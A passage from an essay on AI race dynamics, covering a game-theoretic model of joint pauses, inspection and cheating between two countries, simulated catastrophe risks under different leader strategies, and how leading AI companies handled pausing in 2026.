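If both countries pause together, neither loses ground, but both keep acquiring chips, so either could secretly restart and advance faster than before. With computing power doubling every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover cheating, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

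Gan then asks how long both countries would accept enough inspection to deter cheating. He gives each country a score of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovering it in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. At the start, the inspections needed to reach that chance lower each country's score by about 0.9, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. After two years they lower it by 1.8, so each country would rather race.

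In Gan's model, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement remains worthwhile for 25.5 months. These figures are only illustrations, because Gan chose the scores and costs.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a country loses something decisive when its rival passes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for 36 months while its rival cheated would fall behind but still finish first, in month 39.6, because the rival would have nobody to copy once it was in front. The shrinking catch-up time matters only if the rival could use a temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the original leader's data centres.

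### What is the lead spent on?

A leader with a year to spare can halt capability research and work on safety, which uses up the lead. It can also use its best models to develop better ones, which may lengthen the lead but leaves less time to make each new model safe. Drexler and Aschenbrenner both wanted the democracies to get far enough ahead to be careful. But the leader may never decide it is far enough ahead, particularly if the rival keeps improving.

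The difference is large in Gan's simulations. At full speed, the leader puts half of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe while the rival races.

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the rival's development also runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
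| Continues at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Continues at full speed, but takes chips from customers to raise safety research to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and gives all its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves its research chips to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Spends only 5% of chips on capabilities and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

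In the model, halting does little good unless the developer moves its research chips to safety. That gives safety research eleven times as many chips, which makes knowledge grow a little over twice as fast. After a year, the danger at each later level of capability is about a ninth of what it would have been. If the chips go to customers instead, the danger is still about 60 per cent of what it would have been.

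The timing of a slowdown also matters. A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives a careless rival time to catch up. The ceiling reduces the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the total risk, including the rival's, from 80 to 97 per cent.

The exact percentages deserve little confidence, because they start from the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and they assume that safety research works. The last column of the table also gives a leader a strong reason not to act alone, because a year's careful work lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent if the leader's success doesn't stop the rival's dangerous project.

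### What did the leading companies do in 2026?

Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this, since a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. But if the best models keep overtaking one another every few weeks, a company that commits to pause only when it has a significant lead may seldom have to pause, and if its competitors adopt the same condition, perhaps none of them will have to.

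OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training in August and September 2026, while it had close competitors. This is hard to explain with the model, in which disaster can happen only after somebody has won the race. A company may have good reasons to stop earlier, such as an accident during training that could harm its customers or bring in regulators.

It would be hard to tell from public rankings whether rivals gained from these pauses. The top model changes often anyway, and a company can keep releasing finished models while it pauses training. Any loss might appear months later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been. Even then, outsiders couldn't identify the loss without knowing what the company had planned to release.

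In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two". Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the American government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

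On Gan's figures, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most without losing its lead, and two years would be far too long. Amodei's proposal would therefore need China to slow down as well, or the United States to gain a much longer lead first. The second option would mean using the present lead to get further ahead, in the hope of using the longer lead for safety later.

Outsiders would also need a way to check how companies used the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that a pause devoted to safety would require someone to verify that capability research had stopped and that the chips assigned to safety were being used for safety research. But the same work can serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.
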